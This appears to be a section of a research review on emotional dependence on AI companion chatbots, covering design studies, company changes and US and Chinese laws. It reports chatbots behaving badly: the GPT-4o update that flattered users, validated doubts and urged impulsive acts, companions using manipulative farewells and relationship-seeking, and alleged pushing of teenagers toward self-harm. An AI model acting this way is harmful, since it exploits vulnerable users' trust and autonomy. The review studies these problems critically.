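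Changing a companion can hurt someone who already loves it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a socially isolated person who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion over more than a year. The person's dependence ended painfully after an update made the companion colder. They felt rejected and manipulated, grieved for it, and left. Participants in the month-long trial used the same version throughout, so the trial doesn't show how quickly a company should make a companion less warm for existing users.

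Another approach is for the AI to encourage users to interact with other people. The Flourish app has a chatbot called Sunnie, which holds short conversations and then suggests activities, some of them social, such as complimenting someone. Cachia and colleagues randomly assigned 486 American students to either six weeks of access to the app or a waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups over the term, but slightly faster among students with the app (p = 0.04), whose sense of belonging also rose a little. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

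These results are encouraging but provide little evidence about dependence, which the researchers did not report. A waiting list is also a weak comparison, since regular check-ins of any kind might have helped. The researchers would have needed a group using the same chatbot without the nudges towards other people to find out whether the nudges made the difference. Students used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, much less than devoted users of AI companions. The app also rewards continued use with badges and streaks, which could work against its aim of steering people towards others. Two of the researchers work for the company.

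Flourish Science's *Study of Student Flourishing*, a larger trial with a planned enrolment of 2,500 students, is testing human contact more directly. It compares using the app with a human buddy and using it alone to see whether the buddy improves results.

| Design | Evidence | Effect on signs of dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Less relationship-seeking | Month-long randomised trial | Less separation distress and less desire for future AI companionship |
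| No memory of earlier conversations | The same trial | Little difference overall |
| An ordinary reply to a goodbye | Randomised experiments lasting one session | People leave sooner; later effects unknown |
| Suggestions for real-life contact | Six-week randomised trial against a waiting list | Dependence not reported; loneliness slightly lower |
| Limits on session length | Proposed | Unknown |
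| Matching the user's level of intimacy instead of escalating | Proposed | Unknown |
| Graduated responses to signs of overreliance | Proposed | Unknown |

Several proposals go further than the evidence. Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap how much a chatbot remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because they argue that memory speeds up attachment. The month-long trial gives this little support, though a longer one might. They also suggest periodic prompts to share the same worry with a friend, relative or professional, and Gupta's team suggests that chatbots encourage people to socialise after an intense conversation. Such prompts are easy to add and seem sensible, but a prompt to call a friend could hurt someone who has no friends, and people with many friends may find it easy to dismiss.

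Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully and stop ending every turn with a question. A company could easily test the second change by removing the closing questions for a random half of its users and checking whether they spent less time in the app and whether they missed that time.

Some users have found their own ways to cut back. Shen and colleagues report that many people delete the app or their account, which works for some but proves difficult and unsuccessful for others. People who used chatbots for role-play had some success with substitutes such as writing stories or joining fan communities. Others credited their recovery to making time for real relationships, which is hardest for people who turned to a companion because they had nobody else.

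## What companies and lawmakers have changed

Most measures in force tell people that they are talking to a machine or refer them to a crisis line. Companies have also made their models less agreeable and better at discouraging reliance, at least on their own tests, but they haven't shown that fewer users become dependent. California and New York will soon restrict flattery, simulated romance and the encouragement of emotional reliance, but only for minors. Adults in those states get little more than a notice, although most research on dependence has focused on adults.

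### Making models less agreeable

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28 and named emotional over-reliance as one of the risks.

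OpenAI added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company concluded that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If ChatGPT tells a user that her furious email to her boss is brilliant, she may press thumbs-up before she finds out how the boss reacts.

OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and the model's standing instructions. Withdrawing the update removed only the extra agreement it had added. The ordinary GPT-4o was still agreeable enough that Ibrahim and colleagues, who wanted a neutral chatbot, needed a second step to remove the validation from its replies.

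Anthropic has also trained its models to be less sycophantic when people ask about relationships. In a June 2025 analysis, Anthropic found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional and fewer than 0.5% involved companionship or role-play. Making relationship advice more honest therefore probably affects more users than changing how Claude behaves as a companion would.

### Tests for emotional reliance

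OpenAI has published a test that comes closer to measuring dependence. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model with the October version. Another AI model checked whether their replies broke OpenAI's policies on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment. If a user wrote that he had stopped seeing his friends because ChatGPT understood him better, a reply would presumably fail if it welcomed this and pass if it asked about the friends.

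The August version of OpenAI's model passed the test 50.7% of the time and the October version 97.6%, so the failure rate fell by about 95%. OpenAI created the test for the October launch and warns that the error rates don't represent average use. It also wrote the policies, trained the model and ran the grading, so an outside test would be more convincing.

The low August score is surprising because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had credited GPT-5 with meaningful improvements in avoiding unhealthy reliance. Both claims can be true if GPT-4o was even worse, or if the new test was much harder than earlier ones. Evidently, a company can report an improvement while its model still fails about half of the hard cases.

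A more basic problem is that the test grades individual replies, not what happens to users. A user could come to depend on ChatGPT through hundreds of kind, sensible replies that would each pass. OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over time, but so far that work covers only self-harm and harm to others, not dependence.

OpenAI could learn more by giving a random group of users a new model a month before everyone else. It could then ask both groups how they would feel about losing ChatGPT, and check whether they had been seeing less of other people.

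### When a companion changes or may close

People who are attached to a companion can experience a safer version as a loss, as Replika's users did when the app stopped offering erotic role-play. ChatGPT users reacted similarly in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Some wrote that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite renewed protests.

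The protests show that some people were distressed, but not how many. It is also hard to tell what they missed, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in tone as well as in how much it agreed with users, and some people had built working habits around the old model. Restoring GPT-4o probably eased their distress, but attached users had to pay to keep a model that OpenAI considered worse at avoiding unhealthy reliance.

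Character.AI made a more drastic change in November 2025, when it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters, after limiting their time for a few weeks. It had faced lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers towards self-harm and suicide, and it settled them in 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. A ban like this protects teenagers who might have become dependent on the characters, but it gives those who already are a few weeks to find someone else to talk to. To weigh the two effects, researchers would need to know how many of the dependent teenagers turned to friends, to another app or to nobody.

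Adult users nearly lost their companions too. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It warned that the platform would shut down completely if nobody bought it, as Tech Times UK's *Disney Wanted Its Characters Gone From Character.AI* (2026) reports. Seven weeks after filing, the company named a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The buyer bid over $32 million and plans to keep the service running. A court must still approve the sale, with a hearing due on December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

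The sale also shows that protecting users' privacy can conflict with preserving their companions. Forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale, saying that the data included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company replied that it is not selling the data to a data buyer, and that the chats must move with the platform so that people can keep their characters. Both sides have a point, because the chat history that preserves a companion also contains its user's secrets. A user who wants to keep that history from the new owner would have to give up the companion.

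Under-18s' accounts will not transfer. This protects teenagers' privacy, and they probably lose less than adults would because they already had no access to open-ended chat. But some may lose old conversations they wanted to keep.

### What the laws require

California's first AI companion law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as customer service bots. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), an analysis by lawyers, concludes that the law probably covers some of the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for company.

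Under SB 243, a company must tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always disclose that the chatbot is AI, take steps against sexually explicit content, and remind the user at least every three hours of continuous use that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

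An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier draft of SB 243 that would have restricted features that encourage people to use a chatbot more, and rewards given at unpredictable intervals, like slot machine payouts. The draft would also have given every user the three-hour notice. Lawmakers dropped all of this from the final version, which contains no rule about emotional dependence.

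They returned to dependence in 2026 with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT gave him tips. OpenAI supported it, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from doing any of the following with a minor:

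- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- using excessive praise or flattery
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to be conscious, capable of emotion or human
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going

By default, companies must also turn off push notifications and memory of earlier conversations, and limit minors to one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. A company must determine each user's age or apply the protections to everyone.

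These duties begin on July 1, 2027. But Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's rules for minors, and that deletion appears to take effect on January 1. If so, for six months California will require neither the three-hour reminder for minors nor any replacement.

The law also requires independent audits, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. A companion app that sells for $32 million is almost certainly exempt, so until then the audits will mainly cover large companies that run general assistants.

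New York's first companion law took effect on November 5, 2025, and applies to users of all ages. Under New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), a companion must tell users that they are not communicating with a human. This notice is required at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. It doesn't have to suggest a break. New York State Senate's *Section 1701 Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services.

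On October 28, 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bans a dozen chatbot features for users under 18. Chatbots may not, for example, build emotional dependency in these users or pretend to be human (Xinhua, *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots*, 2026), or pretend to be a friend (Yanes, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, 2026).

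New York can seek penalties of up to $25,000. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that courts could also order a company to shut down a chatbot and destroy data. A shutdown would protect future users but abruptly end the companionship for users already attached to the chatbot.

The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed broader draft rules for humanlike AI services in December 2025. The draft would bar companies from designing a service to replace users' social lives or addict them. It would require a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use, extra reminders for users who seem overly dependent, and a guardian's consent before a minor uses AI for emotional companionship. Companies would also have to let users leave companions easily, which would address the manipulative farewells De Freitas and colleagues found. Unlike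 the American restrictions on dependence, most of these rules would protect adults too.

The table separates the American laws and company measures that address how a chatbot behaves from those that only inform users or respond to a crisis.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | All ChatGPT users | Completed in 2025 | Sycophancy |
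| OpenAI's October 2025 changes | All ChatGPT users | Introduced in October 2025 | Emotional reliance and crisis response |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat | Minors | Introduced in November 2025 | Access to companions |
| California's SB 243 | All users, with extra rules for known minors | In force | Disclosure, breaks for minors and crisis response |
| New York's first law | All users | In force | Disclosure and crisis response |
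| New York's second law | Minors | Starts January 1, 2027 | Relationship-seeking and emotional dependency |
| California's Adam's Law | Minors | Most duties start July 1, 2027 | Flattery, relationship-seeking, time limits and crisis response |

### Flattery and agreement

Adam's Law restricts praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context, but it does not restrict agreement. A June 2026 draft, described in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), would have gone further by restricting "excessively sycophantic" replies. It defined sycophancy as validating a user's preferences or desires with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, and counted it as excessive if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy.

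Suppose a 15-year-old tells an AI companion that she has stopped answering a friend who hurt her feelings. The final rule would probably prohibit the companion from calling her the wisest person it has ever met, but it would probably allow a calm reply that she was right and owes the friend nothing, because that reply contains no praise.

The second kind of reply is closer to what Ibrahim and colleagues tested. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose work the committee's analysis cites, approval had about the same effect with or without a warm tone. A company could therefore remove the compliments and keep most of the effect.

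Still, the draft would have been hard to enforce. A prosecutor would have had to show that a chatbot's agreement with a child was meant to keep her talking, or mainly had that effect, and that it impaired her autonomy. Excessive praise is easier to recognise in a transcript. A more workable rule might require companies to test how often their chatbots side with users who are clearly in the wrong, and to publish the results.

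The evidence better supports the rules on relationship-seeking, because Adam's Law covers several behaviours that increased attachment in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial. That trial gives less support to the default against memory, though all its participants were adults.

Some behaviours will be hard to classify. A companion that writes "I missed you" arguably claims to have emotions, but a company could call the phrase a figure of speech. The most effective farewell tactic, hinting that there is one more thing to say, doesn't openly discourage users from taking a break. New York's ban on "building emotional dependency" raises a similar difficulty because many questionnaires don't distinguish dependence from fondness, and automated methods have so far missed the clearest signs of dependence.

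### Whether reminders help

Supporters of reminders think they weaken the illusion of talking to a person. New York assemblyman Alex Bores argues in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a companion is AI but gradually start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts this process before they become attached. His argument gets some support from Volpato and colleagues' study, in which users seemed to forget they were talking to a machine, and from the experiments in which a reminder weakened the effect of humanlike household products.

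Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study chatbots and health, have argued that mandatory reminders that a chatbot isn't human could do harm. People who seek out a companion chatbot already know this, so they learn nothing from the reminder. But it may hurt an isolated person who has just confided in the chatbot and has no one else to talk to. Some people also confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. A reminder might reassure them and encourage them to disclose more, which is the opposite of what Bores expects.

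The evidence on AI labels partly supports both sides. Labels make people feel less heard, so reminding them that they are talking to an AI could reduce comfort as well as attachment. In De Freitas and colleagues' 15-minute experiment, participants still felt relief when they knew the chatbot was an AI, but they had no bond with it and weren't interrupted by a reminder in the middle of a painful conversation.

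No published trial appears to have tested these legally required reminders on people who are attached to a companion. Any effect would also depend on how often people see them. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening never reaches the three-hour mark in a single conversation. In New York, that person would see the opening notice every evening and would probably stop reading it within weeks. In California, an adult who already knew that the companion was AI might never see a notice.

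People who talk for three hours without a break are more likely to be dependent, but some will be absorbed in a story and others may be in distress. The same reminder could mildly annoy someone absorbed in a story and be painful for someone in distress. China's draft would tie some reminders to signs of dependence instead of elapsed time, which makes more sense in principle but only works if companies can detect those signs.

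SB 243 combines a prompt to take a break with a reminder that the companion isn't human, but these also work in different ways. The break prompt might help someone who has lost track of time, and it needn't mention whether the companion cares. New York requires only the reminder, but companies may add to it. They could randomly assign users to see the reminder alone, with a suggestion to take a break, or with a suggestion to message a friend, and then compare how long users stay, how they feel the next day and whether they contact anyone.
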